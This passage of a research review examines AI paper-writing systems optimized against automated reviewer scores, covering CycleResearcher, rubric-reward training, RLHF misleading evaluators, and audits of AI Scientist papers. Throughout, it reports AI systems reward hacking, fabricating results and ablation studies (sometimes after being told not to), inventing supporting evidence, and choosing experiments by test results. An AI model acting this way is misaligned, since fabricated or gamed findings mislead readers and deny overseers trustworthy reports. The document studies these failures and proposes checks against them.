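Unlike best-of-n selection and revision loops, training on reviewer scores changes the writing model itself, so anything the reviewer overrates can become a habit in later papers. Training also picks up reviewer errors that are too small to matter much in selection. Suppose a stock phrase adds 0.1 to a draft's score on average, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. If two drafts are equally good and only one has the phrase, that draft wins about 55.6% of the time. This barely affects a single choice, but over 4,000 such pairs the phrase would be on the winning side about 2,225 times instead of 2,000, an excess of about seven standard deviations. Training on those pairs would make the phrase more common.

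### How CycleResearcher learned to write

In *CycleResearcher*, the best-documented attempt to train a paper writer on reviewer scores, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write machine-learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to score them. The approach still seems rare. Wu and colleagues give *CycleResearcher* as the example in their survey, where the other reinforcement-learning systems train reviewers, not writers.

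The team built CycleReviewer by fine-tuning an open model with 123 billion parameters on the human reviews of about 4,200 submissions to ICLR 2024. It simulates several referees, starting with the harshest, and averages their ratings to score a paper. The team tested it by leaving out one of a paper's human reviewers and measuring how far its score fell from the mean rating of the others. The average error was 0.92 points, against 1.16 for the reviewer left out. That is a reduction of about 21%, although the abstract of the team's paper gives 26.89%. The test favors CycleReviewer somewhat, because its score is an average, which is less noisy than a single person's rating. It correctly predicted whether papers were accepted 74% of the time, compared with 75% for individual experts.

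The team built the writer, CycleResearcher, by fine-tuning models of 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters on 12,696 accepted papers. The model receives a list of references with their abstracts, then alternates between outlining and writing. It produces the abstract, introduction and method first, then the experiments and results, and finally the conclusion.

CycleResearcher runs no experiments. Weng and colleagues state that they had the model fabricate its results to speed up training. In the blurring example, draft B reported an experiment that the pipeline had run once, whereas a CycleResearcher draft would have made up the two-point gain. Because the experimental results were all fabricated, the reward could depend only on whether they looked convincing in the manuscript.

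The team then collected the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers and used a third of them in each round of training. For each list, the model wrote three papers and CycleReviewer scored them. The highest-scoring paper became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example. The model trained on these pairs once, then wrote new papers for the next round. This kept the comparisons relevant to the model's current writing, but CycleReviewer stayed fixed. The process therefore missed the gain that Gao and colleagues predicted from retraining the reward model between stages, and each round gave the model new examples of whatever CycleReviewer overrated.

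The training objective is SimPO, short for simple preference optimization. For a reference list x, a preferred paper y₊ and a rejected paper y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( (β/|y₊|)·log π(y₊|x) − (β/|y₋|)·log π(y₋|x) − γ ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes paper y, |y| is the paper's length in tokens, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Dividing by length gives an average log-probability per token, so the loss doesn't favor a paper just for being short. β scales this average, and γ is the margin by which the preferred paper's scaled average should exceed the other's. The loss uses only the order of the two reviewer scores, so a pair scored 5.1 and 5.0 counts as much as a pair scored 8 and 3, even though the first difference may be noise.

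The loss can fall even when the preferred paper becomes less probable. For example, if β = 2, γ = 0.5, and both papers start with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, the loss is 0.97. If the preferred paper drops to −1.1 and the rejected one to −1.6, the loss falls to 0.47, although the model is now less likely to write either paper. Weng and colleagues guarded against this by adding a second term, −λ·log π(y₊|x), which rewards the model for keeping the preferred paper probable. Without this term, the model repeated itself and made serious errors, and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

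SimPO also omits the frozen copy of the starting model that related methods use for comparison. This saves memory but removes a term that limits how far the paper-writing model drifts from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall even with methods that keep such a term.

Truncation during preference training may also have weakened the link between the score and what the model learned. The papers and outlines used for fine-tuning averaged 28,000 tokens, but preference training cut texts off at 18,000 tokens for the smallest model and 10,000 for the other two. If the generated papers were about as long, CycleReviewer scored the whole paper, but preference training mainly changed how the model wrote the earlier parts. A low score for weak experiments could then have changed how the model wrote introductions.

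### Higher scores and expert ratings

CycleReviewer also did the final scoring, so these results come from the guiding reviewer.

| Papers | Average score | Accepted by CycleReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers accepted at conferences | 5.69 | not given |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 30% |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion parameters | 5.36 | 35% |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion | 5.38 | 34% |
| CycleResearcher, 123 billion | 5.15 | 24% |
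| The 12-billion model before preference training | 5.12 | 30% |
| AI Scientist (2024 version) | 4.31 | 0% |

Two of the three models outscored human preprints, although the models had invented their results. Most of this success came from imitating accepted papers. The 12-billion-parameter model already scored 5.12 before any preference training, and it scored 5.21 after one round and 5.36 after further rounds.

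Selection raised scores much more than preference training did. When the team generated 100 papers with the trained 12-billion-parameter model and kept the best, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02. If the scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.66, so choosing the better of just two papers would add about 0.37. Preference training added only 0.24, though the trained model doesn't need a reviewer to get that gain on a new paper.

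Weng and colleagues then asked three experts in language technology to rate ten of these best-of-100 papers under the ICLR guidelines. The experts' average was 4.8, compared with 5.5 for human submissions to ICLR 2024 and 6.4 for accepted ones. CycleReviewer had scored papers selected this way 1.3 points above accepted papers, while the experts' average was 1.6 points below.

Some of that reversal may come from the comparison. The 5.5 and 6.4 are ratings by the conference's own reviewers, who may have been more lenient than the three experts, and CycleReviewer's accepted papers came from several conferences. But a gap of nearly three points is hard to explain this way. The experts didn't rate any unselected papers, so we can't tell whether choosing from 100 gave slightly better papers, worse ones or made no difference. They also read only the main text, so they couldn't judge whether the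 results were true.

The paper's main safeguards address misuse. They include watermarks, a license that requires disclosure, and a detector that identifies the models' papers with over 97% accuracy. Weng and colleagues offer only a plan against reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. They acknowledge that the writing model could exploit superficial patterns that CycleReviewer overrates, and propose updating the two models together in future. That would help only if CycleReviewer learned from new human judgments of the writing model's latest papers, because retraining it on the old reviews would leave its errors in place.

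A different reviewer later gave CycleResearcher much lower scores. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on structured reviews, gave six public papers from the 12-billion model an average score of 3.92. The difference between this and the other reviewer's 5.36 is not a reliable measure of inflation. The two reviewers learned from different data, so a 5 from one may not mean the same as a 5 from the other, even though both score from 1 to 10. The papers also differed, and developers often publish their better examples.

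CycleResearcher's lead over the AI Scientist is a fairer check, because both reviewers scored ten papers from the AI Scientist's first version. The lead was 1.05 points with CycleReviewer and 0.62 with DeepReviewer, which had no part in CycleResearcher's training. We would expect a smaller lead with DeepReviewer if some of CycleResearcher's score came from fitting CycleReviewer, but with so few papers, the difference could also be due to chance.

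### Rubric rewards for research plans

More recent work trains models to write research plans, which need no results and so remove the incentive to fabricate them. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) uses language models to extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers. For example, one goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models use when they call software tools, and one criterion requires the plan to say when to stop revising that documentation.

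A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them. The grader saw the criteria and a reference solution, while the writer saw only the goal. A criterion counted as satisfied if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of criteria satisfied, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words. The team added this limit after early runs produced much longer plans. A longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion, and language-model judges tend to prefer longer text.

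For each goal, the model wrote eight plans, and training made those with above-average rewards more probable. Goel and colleagues tracked progress with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, which applied the same criteria but did not supply the reward. The frozen grader's scores rose throughout training, but from around step 120 the stronger model's scores no longer kept pace. The later plans also contained superfluous details that may have led the frozen grader to score them too highly. The team therefore used the version of the plan-writing model from step 100.

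This is the closest published result for research writing to the curves of Gao and colleagues. However, Claude had also helped choose the criteria, so it was not a fully independent check. Its score is also a poor proxy for expert judgment. When a panel of three leading models, including Claude, compared plans, the panel's agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

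Twenty-five machine-learning experts also compared the step-100 model's plans with the original model's for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the original model's.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the stated requirements | 77.1% |
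| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without unnecessary complexity | 36.4% |

Stopping early therefore gave a real improvement, but the plans also got worse in a way that the reward didn't reflect. During training, the frozen grader's scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while Claude's fell. The experts' feasibility ratings suggest that the plans did become less efficient. The experts rated no plans from after step 120, so we don't know whether their overall preference would have faded with more training.

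Goel and colleagues also found that removing the KL penalty helped in a smaller experiment with a 4-billion-parameter writer. After 200 steps, Claude judged 29.7% of criteria satisfied without the penalty and 23.3% with it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the penalty works like early stopping, because the unpenalized model may have moved further from its starting point in the same number of steps while it was still improving.

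The divergence at step 120 shows that specific criteria don't prevent overoptimization, but they may still make a grader harder to fool than a single overall rating does. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to search for sources and write cited answers, argues that concrete criteria make scores less susceptible to the judge's biases.

Poorly chosen criteria can also let a plan earn part of its reward by restating the question. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether each criterion in the machine-learning set of Goel and colleagues could be inferred from the question alone, and it judged that 31% could. Some of this overlap is deliberate, because a good plan should meet the constraints in its goal. But restating a constraint is much easier than satisfying it, and a lenient grader may give credit for the restatement.

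Wang and colleagues reduced the overlap to 3.7% by writing each question from a paper's goal and background and basing the criteria on its method and experiments. They then trained Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the model learned to write as if it could see the criteria, and in the second, the criteria served as the reward. The largest model's average over five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6. In a longer run of the first stage alone, the smallest model's score on a benchmark of research questions peaked at around step 200 and then fell. The team attributes the decline to overfitting to the criteria.

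These results are weaker evidence than the expert study because the model that scored the benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had also written PaperGym's criteria and measured the overlap. The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of the overlap. In a three-way comparison, models trained on PaperGym won 58% of the time and models trained on another dataset won 28%, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

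### When neither model can see the evidence

No published study appears to plot a reviewer's reward against the audited quality of the papers during training. CycleResearcher reports one set of expert ratings, taken after both training and selection. Goel and colleagues report a curve, but it is for plans rather than papers, and the check is another language model. The closest measured case in which approval rose but correctness did not comes from outside research writing.

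In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgments. They considered separately whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what reward it earns in training. The two tasks were answering a question about a long story, with an argument for the answer, and writing a program.

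For the story questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. Actual correctness was measured with an average of 34 tests per problem. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

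| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same questions. On the stories, the trained models invented or cherry-picked supporting evidence. On the programs, they wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

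In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticize this design. They found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 each. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

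Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving the full story to both the writer and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as it had when they reran the original setup. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two settings. They report that Wen's team replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation.

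The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary chatbot training makes models misleading, but it makes the experiment more relevant to AI-written papers. The writer and the judge both lacked the story, much as CycleResearcher had no experiments to report and CycleReviewer had no records to check. In both cases, the writer couldn't find out what was true and the judge couldn't reward it for being right.

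Encouragingly, the same kind of reward improved accuracy once both the writer and the reviewer could read the story that served as evidence. Automated research systems now often run real experiments but show the reviewer only the manuscript, so the reviewer can't check it against the evidence. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both models at once, so their results don't show whether giving the evidence to the writer alone would be enough.

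## Reports and audits of papers from working research systems

The experts who rated CycleResearcher's papers saw only the text, which described experiments that were never run. Developers of systems that run real experiments can check more, because they have the code and logs behind each manuscript. Some have published their findings alongside an automated reviewer's scores for the same papers. In each case, someone chose which papers to examine, and that choice limits what we can conclude from the comparison.

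### Validation on human-written papers

Before scoring any of the AI Scientist's papers, Yamada and colleagues tested its reviewer on human-written papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. The reviewer wrongly rejected 17% of the accepted papers, compared with 52% for the human committees in the NeurIPS experiment, but it also had the high rate of false acceptances described earlier. ICLR had accepted about 35% of the papers in the older test set, so with these error rates, about half of the papers the reviewer accepted were ones ICLR had rejected.

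That share would be much worse for a pipeline that writes mostly weak papers. Suppose that 2% of its papers deserve acceptance and the reviewer's error rates stay the same. The reviewer would rightly accept 1.7% of the papers and wrongly accept 44%, so fewer than 4% of the accepted papers would deserve it. This would happen without any optimization for the reviewer's score, and with a reviewer whose balanced accuracy matches that of human committees.

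The error rates may also not hold for papers optimized against the reviewer's score, because they are averages over papers whose authors had mostly run their experiments and had never seen this reviewer's scores. Besides favoring whatever the reviewer overrates, a pipeline may produce faults that are rare in human papers, such as an ablation table for experiments that were never run. A reviewer could miss all of these faults and still do well on a test set that contains very few of them.

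Recognizing polish may also have helped the reviewer do well on the test. The rejected papers were original submissions, while the accepted ones were final versions that their authors could improve after review. Yamada and colleagues expect this to cause only a slight bias. But if the reviewer used polish to tell the two groups apart, a pipeline could polish a paper of any quality in the same way.

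A single instruction in the prompt can also greatly change how many of the same papers the reviewer accepts. When the team told the reviewer to reject if uncertain, its false acceptances fell from 45% to 18% and its false rejections rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%.

### Newer models and larger searches

Yamada and colleagues then used the reviewer to compare versions of their own system. They tried eleven underlying models and found that scores rose with the model's release date. Each model wrote only six papers when the system wrote its code from scratch (two write-ups for each of three ideas), and only three when people supplied starting code.

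Some of this trend is probably real improvement, since several of the older models often failed to finish a paper. The team's own reading of the papers partly supports the scores. They judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's papers the best and GPT-4o's second, and they report that the automated reviewer's scores matched this ranking. Claude did have the highest mean score on all three research topics, but DeepSeek Coder scored slightly above GPT-4o on two of them (2.63 against 2.60 and 2.81 against 2.67). The scores seem good enough to separate the best system from the worst, but not to rank those in between.

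Scores also rose when the system could try more experiments. The AI Scientist searches a tree in which each node is one attempt at an experiment, and a language model chooses the most promising node to build on. The team varied the search from 4 to 32 nodes, generated six papers at each size and reviewed every paper five times. They calculated the error bars as if these were 30 independent results, but reviewing the same paper again adds little information about how other papers would score. If most of the variation is between papers, the true standard errors could be up to √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

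A larger search can also raise the score by finding more impressive results, even when the method is no better. This happens if the system keeps experiments because their results happened to come out well.

### Choosing experiments by their test results

Luo and colleagues tested directly for this kind of selection in the AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, a pipeline that reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report. The task was to classify strings of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. For each system, the team extracted five candidate experiments from the logs of each of 20 research projects. They chose candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results.

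The system's own selection step then picked the best of the five under two conditions. The control left the results unchanged. In the other condition, the team reversed the test results, so the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. The team ran each choice ten times, for 200 trials per condition. A system that ignored test results would choose the same way in both conditions.

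| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, control | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly relied on the test results, the AI Scientist more so. When the worst candidate had the best test result, the AI Scientist chose it in about half of the trials. This reversal is artificial, because methods that do well in validation usually do well on the test set too. In an ordinary project, relying on test results would more often decide between candidates that are about equally good.

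Even then, choosing the best method by its test score inflates the reported result. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent. On a test set of 500 examples, the best of the five will, on average, appear about 2.4 percentage points more accurate than it is. On 10,000 examples, the excess is only about 0.5 points. The excess would be smaller if the methods made the same mistakes, and larger if the search covered more than five methods. Some of the rise in reviewer scores with larger searches could therefore come from luckier results, although neither study checked this.

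In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a perfect classifier could reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in 3 of 20 runs, and 97.5% in a fourth run where the ceiling was 70%. These runs had used subsampled or invented data. If the resulting paper left this out, a reviewer would see a method that beat the best known result by 20 to 30 points.

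The choice of datasets could also inflate the results. Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 datasets with uninformative names, at five levels of difficulty. Datasets from the easiest level made up 18% of the AI Scientist's choices, and 47% when the prompt also listed the best known accuracy on each dataset. Agent Laboratory had a less worrying bias and usually chose the first four datasets on the list.

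### Detecting these faults from the manuscript

To find out how many of these faults a reader could catch, Luo and colleagues built 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
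|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The study's design partly explains the gap for test data used in training. This fault was rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team added it by hand, changing the code and editing the logs to match. They don't mention changing the manuscripts. If they didn't, the papers contained no clue to the fault, and no one reading them alone could have beaten chance. The 45.5% would then reflect missing information rather than a weak model. The setup is still fairly realistic, since a system that trains on its test data is unlikely to report it.

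Selection by test results arose without the researchers' help, so it is the more natural test of detection. From the paper alone, the model flagged 32% of the projects with this fault and 25% of those without it. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%.

False alarms would limit such a detector's usefulness. Across all four faults, it wrongly flagged 30% of clean projects even when it had the full record. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

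### A workshop paper and the code behind it

Human reviewers face the same limitation, as the AI Scientist's best-known paper shows. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI systems but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

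The team chose these papers by hand from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. They looked for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and correctly tested the idea, and clean formatting. Their criteria did not include the automated reviewer's score. The experiment therefore shows what the system could produce with help from people who had seen the code, but not what human reviewers would think of papers selected for a high automated score.

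The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so one acceptance out of three was below that rate. With so few papers, though, this could happen by chance. If each of the three had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted 22% of the time.

The automated reviewer's verdicts on the same papers depended on its instructions. With its usual prompt, which sets the standard of a leading conference, it judged all three below that standard. After the team adapted the prompt to a workshop, it accepted one, the same paper that human reviewers had accepted. Picking one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of matching their choice.

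The accepted paper tested a penalty meant to help a neural network handle new combinations of arithmetic operations, and reported that the penalty didn't help. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. A network can answer those examples from memory, so the test was less likely to detect a benefit limited to new examples.

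The published reviews don't mention the overlap, which the reviewers had no way to see. The paper's text also seems to have misled one reviewer. Yamada and colleagues note that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, when the code applied it to the input embeddings. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as acting on the hidden state.

The team assessed the papers more strictly than the workshop did. They judged that one of the three met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. They also advise against taking the system's scientific claims at face value.

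Even errors that are plain from the text can get into a finished paper. An earlier AI Scientist paper, which the team chose as a case study, reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower values of its main measure were better. It also named the wrong type of graphics processor, because the system had no record of which one it had used. The main numerical results matched the logs exactly. The team considers the paper's deeper faults hard to identify without expertise in the field, and the automated reviewer caught only some of them.

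### When the higher-scoring drafts were less truthful

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* comes closest to testing best-of-n selection on real papers. The system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a way to improve the method, runs experiments and writes up the result. Its developers generated six papers from each of three published ones. For each set of six, an author who knew the original work well read the papers, results and code, then picked the paper that seemed best.

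The writing stage included three rounds of revision guided partly by the AI Scientist's reviewers, which ran on GPT-4o. The developers then scored the resulting papers with DeepReviewer, which they had not used in the revision. They also used it to score public papers from five other systems.

| System | Papers | Mean score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 10 | 3.30 | 2.00, 4.25 |
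| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 2.50, 4.25 |
| AI Scientist, second version | 3 | 2.75 | 2.50, 3.25 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 | 3.00, 5.00 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 | 4.00, 5.00 |
| Jr. AI Scientist, selected papers | 3 | 5.75 | 5.00, 6.25 |

Hand selection explains only a small part of the lead. All 18 papers together averaged 5.30, still higher than any other system's mean, and the other systems' public papers were probably selected too. The Jr. AI Scientist also had an easier task, since it began with a good paper, working code and a list of references.

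The AI Scientist's scores are harder to explain. Its second version scored below its first, although the second produced the workshop paper. The three papers in the table are probably the workshop submissions. If so, DeepReviewer gave at most 3.25 to a paper that human reviewers had rated 6.33 on average. Workshop reviewers apply a lower standard, which may account for some of the gap.

The developers' choices tended to agree with DeepReviewer's scores. But in one of the three sets of six papers, they chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50. When they read the higher-scoring papers, they found more invented numbers and unsupported claims than in the one they had chosen. Selecting the highest-scoring paper in that set would therefore have picked a less truthful one.

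This fits the pattern in Wahi's first example, where a score that was informative across ordinary outputs failed among the highest-scoring ones. But this is only one set of six papers, and the developers knew the scores when they looked for faults. The differences of 0.25 and 0.50 are also small enough that chance could explain the order.

### Fabricated ablations and the score

The same report describes how a reviewer's feedback led to fabrication. When the feedback was that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some, and the score went up. The writing stage came after the experiments were over, so the agent had no way to produce new evidence when the feedback called for it.

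Hatzel and colleagues' editor made little use of explicit permission to fabricate, but the agent in this report fabricated without permission and sometimes continued after the developers told it not to invent data or results. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the experiments the system had actually run helped more than this instruction. This suggests that the agent sometimes fabricated because it had too little information to fulfill a request. The report doesn't give the frequency of fabrication or the number of points it added, so we can't compare its effect with the gains from rewriting.

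One of the revision prompts may have made matters worse. It instructed a model to check the manuscript's numbers against the records, which should help, and not to request new experiments. But its instructions for suggestions on each section also included "Instead of flagging claims as overstated, suggest how to rephrase or restructure the narrative". This encourages the revision loop to make weak claims more compelling when it should be correcting them.

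The developers then inspected the three selected papers against the code and results. They were checking accuracy and didn't try to judge novelty or significance. They found no citations of nonexistent papers and no use of test data in training. However, they did find:

- citations of real papers in places where they were irrelevant
- unclear descriptions of methods, including a step that the final experiments never used
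- claims about figures that the figures didn't support
- descriptions, in two of the three papers, of extra experiments that the system had never run.

The invented experiments were in the supporting analyses, which readers are less likely to examine closely than the main results. *BadScientist* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that fabricated papers could pass automated reviewers.

Some faults arise before the writing begins. One of the three original papers concerns a method for distinguishing images of familiar categories from all other images. The usual test code processes the two kinds in separate batches. During development, the system repeatedly added a step that adjusted each image's score using the statistics of its batch. Because every image in a batch was of the same kind, this step used information that wouldn't be available in real use, and performance appeared to improve. The developers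 recognized the error because they knew the field, but someone reading a manuscript would see only that the new method had beaten the old one.

The system also revises its method up to 50 times and stops as soon as one version beats the original, so a method that is no better gets many chances to win by luck. The developers acknowledge that some of the successful methods may have worked only by chance and might not generalize to other datasets.

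### Reviews from Agents4Science

The developers also submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference organized by Stanford University and Together AI. The conference required AI systems to be the main authors. The reviewers were also AI systems (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4), which received examples of past ICLR reviews.

The conference rejected the papers. The reviewers said that the improvements over the original methods were small, the ideas incremental, the theory thin and the comparisons with other methods missing. The developers accept all four criticisms but add that most of the accepted papers involved human help, so rejection doesn't necessarily mean their system is weak.

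These reviews are some evidence that automated reviewers can recognize modest work when it is well presented, but they give less reason to trust the reviewers on correctness. The reviewers generally praised the papers as technically sound and their ablation studies as comprehensive. In the later papers, the developers found invented material most often in ablations and similar analyses. Those were different papers from the ones reviewed, so we can't say that the reviewers praised fabricated experiments, only that they had no means of checking whether the experiments were real.

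### Verdicts from the original researchers

In the AI Scientist and Jr. AI Scientist reports, the developers inspected papers from their own systems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the researchers who had written that submission to grade the agent's paper. These researchers had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work more closely than most reviewers. The developers of Agent Laboratory, by contrast, had relied on randomly assigned volunteers with research training.

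The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. It completed all the engineering without help, but the original researchers gave the two papers overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Originality received the highest scores, 3 and 2 out of 4. Quality, which covered the soundness of the experiments and conclusions, received 2 and 1. The agent had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

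Kirgis and colleagues also collected automated verdicts, because the agent had instructions to send its drafts for AI review, which it did using another model instance and outside reviewing tools. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agent's own review process never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews identified many of the problems that the original researchers later found. In this study, automated and human judgments still broadly agreed after these revisions.

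This is an exception to the pattern of rising scores. In *LLM-REVal*, every model-written paper had reached the acceptance threshold after at most two revisions. The difference may partly be due to how the agent responded to criticism, which was mostly to add caveats to its existing findings and continue with the same approach. Caveats can make a paper more honest, but they don't supply missing evidence, and automated reviewers in *Style over Substance?* gave lower scores to less confident wording. The AI reviews may also have been stricter than those in the earlier loops.

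The reviews therefore identified real faults, but the agent did not fix them, even though both runs ended with over half of the budget for model calls unspent. Automated criticism can be accurate and still do little to improve a paper if the writing system responds with text when a new experiment is needed.

The original researchers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases but think the papers were so weak that neither changed the verdicts. A repeat of one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may respond better to criticism.

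The original researchers graded only the finished papers, not the earlier drafts, so we can't tell from their ratings whether dozens of rounds of automated review made the papers better, worse or just more cautious.

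## Ways to keep the score informative

Few developers can ask the researchers behind an unpublished study to grade every draft, so automated scores will probably keep guiding most of this work. A paper's score can rise without the paper getting better because of chance, one model's quirks, or mistakes that all reviewers share. A check that catches one of these may miss the others, so the right safeguard depends on why the score rose.

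### Fresh scores for the final version

Gains due to chance are the easiest to remove, by scoring the selected version again with new reviews. Suppose a paper averages 5.5, and a revision loop keeps the version with the highest score, a 6.5. Five new reviews give that version 6, 6, 6, 5.5 and 5.5, an average of 5.8, so 0.7 of the apparent one-point gain was noise. The loop kept this version partly because its score happened to be high. The new reviews played no part in that choice, so their average doesn't have the same bias.

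Even the remaining 0.3 is uncertain for a single paper. If repeated reviews of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the original also gets five new reviews, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32. A study would need about nine papers for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3, and more if the gain varied between papers.

Noise like this is common. Hatzel and colleagues had four open models review each paper three times, and the scores varied for 40.5% of papers. For 22.1%, they differed by more than half a point on the five-point scale. Averages over the whole set barely changed between runs, so one review per paper may be enough to compare large groups but not to choose between two similar drafts.

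The original paper needs fresh reviews too, especially if the pipeline chose it for revision because of a low score. Re-reviewing unedited papers, as in the control where 27% of scores rose, shows how much scores move by chance. Researchers have used both checks on papers under optimization. But neither check removes systematic errors, because a reviewer that overrates the word "consistently" will do so in all five new reviews. The new scores also stop being a fair test once the pipeline uses them to pick another version.

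### Held-out reviewers and the transfer ratio

A held-out reviewer can detect gains that depend on the guiding reviewer's quirks. The transfer ratio expresses how much of the gain carries over:

transfer ratio = held-out reviewer's gain / guiding reviewer's gain.

Both gains should come from fresh reviews. If the held-out gain in the example above were 0.2, the ratio would be 0.2 when divided by the apparent gain of 1.0, but 0.67 when divided by the real gain of 0.3.

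In Yang and colleagues' presentation-only loop, the ratio averaged 0.62 but ranged from 0.16 to 1.61 across pairs of models. Some ratios exceeded 1 because Sonnet 4 raised its scores more than the other models did, whichever model had guided the revision. Dividing the held-out model's gain by the gain that same model gave when it was the guiding reviewer corrects for this.

| Guiding reviewer | Held-out reviewer | Transfer ratio | Held-out gain relative to that model's gain as guide |
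|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Sonnet 4 | GPT-5-mini | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | 1.61 | 0.85 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | Sonnet 4 | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

A held-out reviewer from a different developer is likely to be a stricter check. The test set was probably too small to trust any single row, but the held-out gain averaged 1.50 points when both models were Claude models and 0.57 when one was a GPT model.

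With enough papers, a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the gain is specific to the guiding reviewer. A high ratio shows much less, because rewording alone can produce one, and AppliedScientist had a ratio of only 0.56 even though it could run new experiments.

A better test would run the same loop twice on the same papers, once with new experiments allowed and once with only text edits, and compare the held-out gains. The difference would estimate how much the experiments added to the score, but it wouldn't show whether they were correct. To check that, the held-out reviewer would need the logs and code, which improved fault detection in Luo and colleagues' study.

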